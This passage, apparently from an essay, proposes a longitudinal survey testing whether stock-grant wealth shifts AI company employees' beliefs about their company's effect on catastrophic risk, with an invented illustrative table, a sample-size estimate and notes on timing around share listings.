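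Researchers could get around this by following the same employees for several years and comparing people who saw the same models but had different amounts of money at stake. These differences arise partly by luck, because technology companies often set a new employee's stock grant in dollars. Someone who joins when the share price is low receives more shares than a colleague who takes the same job six months later at a higher price. If the price then jumps, two people who attend the same meetings can end up with very different amounts of wealth.

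The researchers should ask separately about the total risk of catastrophe and about the effect of the person's own company on it, since the second belief is easier to distort. The table shows invented answers to the question of how many percentage points the company adds to the risk. A negative answer means the person thinks the company lowers the risk.

| | Before the shares are listed | A year later | Change |
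|---|---|---|---|
| Staff whose shares gained little | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Staff whose shares gained a lot | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

The first group became slightly less confident in the company, presumably because of what everyone there learned during the year. The other group learned the same things but became more confident, so the money appears to have moved their answers by 0.8 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of three points, the researchers would need about 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The study would need fewer than half as many people as signed the July letter.

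A study like this could also test the other explanations. Researchers could ask people at the start why they build AI and what would convince them that the reason no longer held, then check whether those whose reason failed by their own standard left, changed their work or found a new reason. They could also ask whether each person would accept a verified slowdown that covered every company and China, and compare the answers by age and by whether a close relative is seriously ill. New employees could answer before their first day, and people who left could keep answering. People often leave or sell shares because they have already changed their minds, so researchers would also need to track whether the answers or the decisions changed first.

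An outside university would be a better host for the survey than the companies, because employees would have to trust that their managers would never see their replies, and a listed company might worry about how a court or a shareholder could use them. The survey would also have to begin before employees can easily sell their shares. Anthropic has already listed, so a study of its listing would need answers that staff gave before November. OpenAI's offering has reportedly slipped towards 2027, which leaves a few months to ask its employees what they believe.
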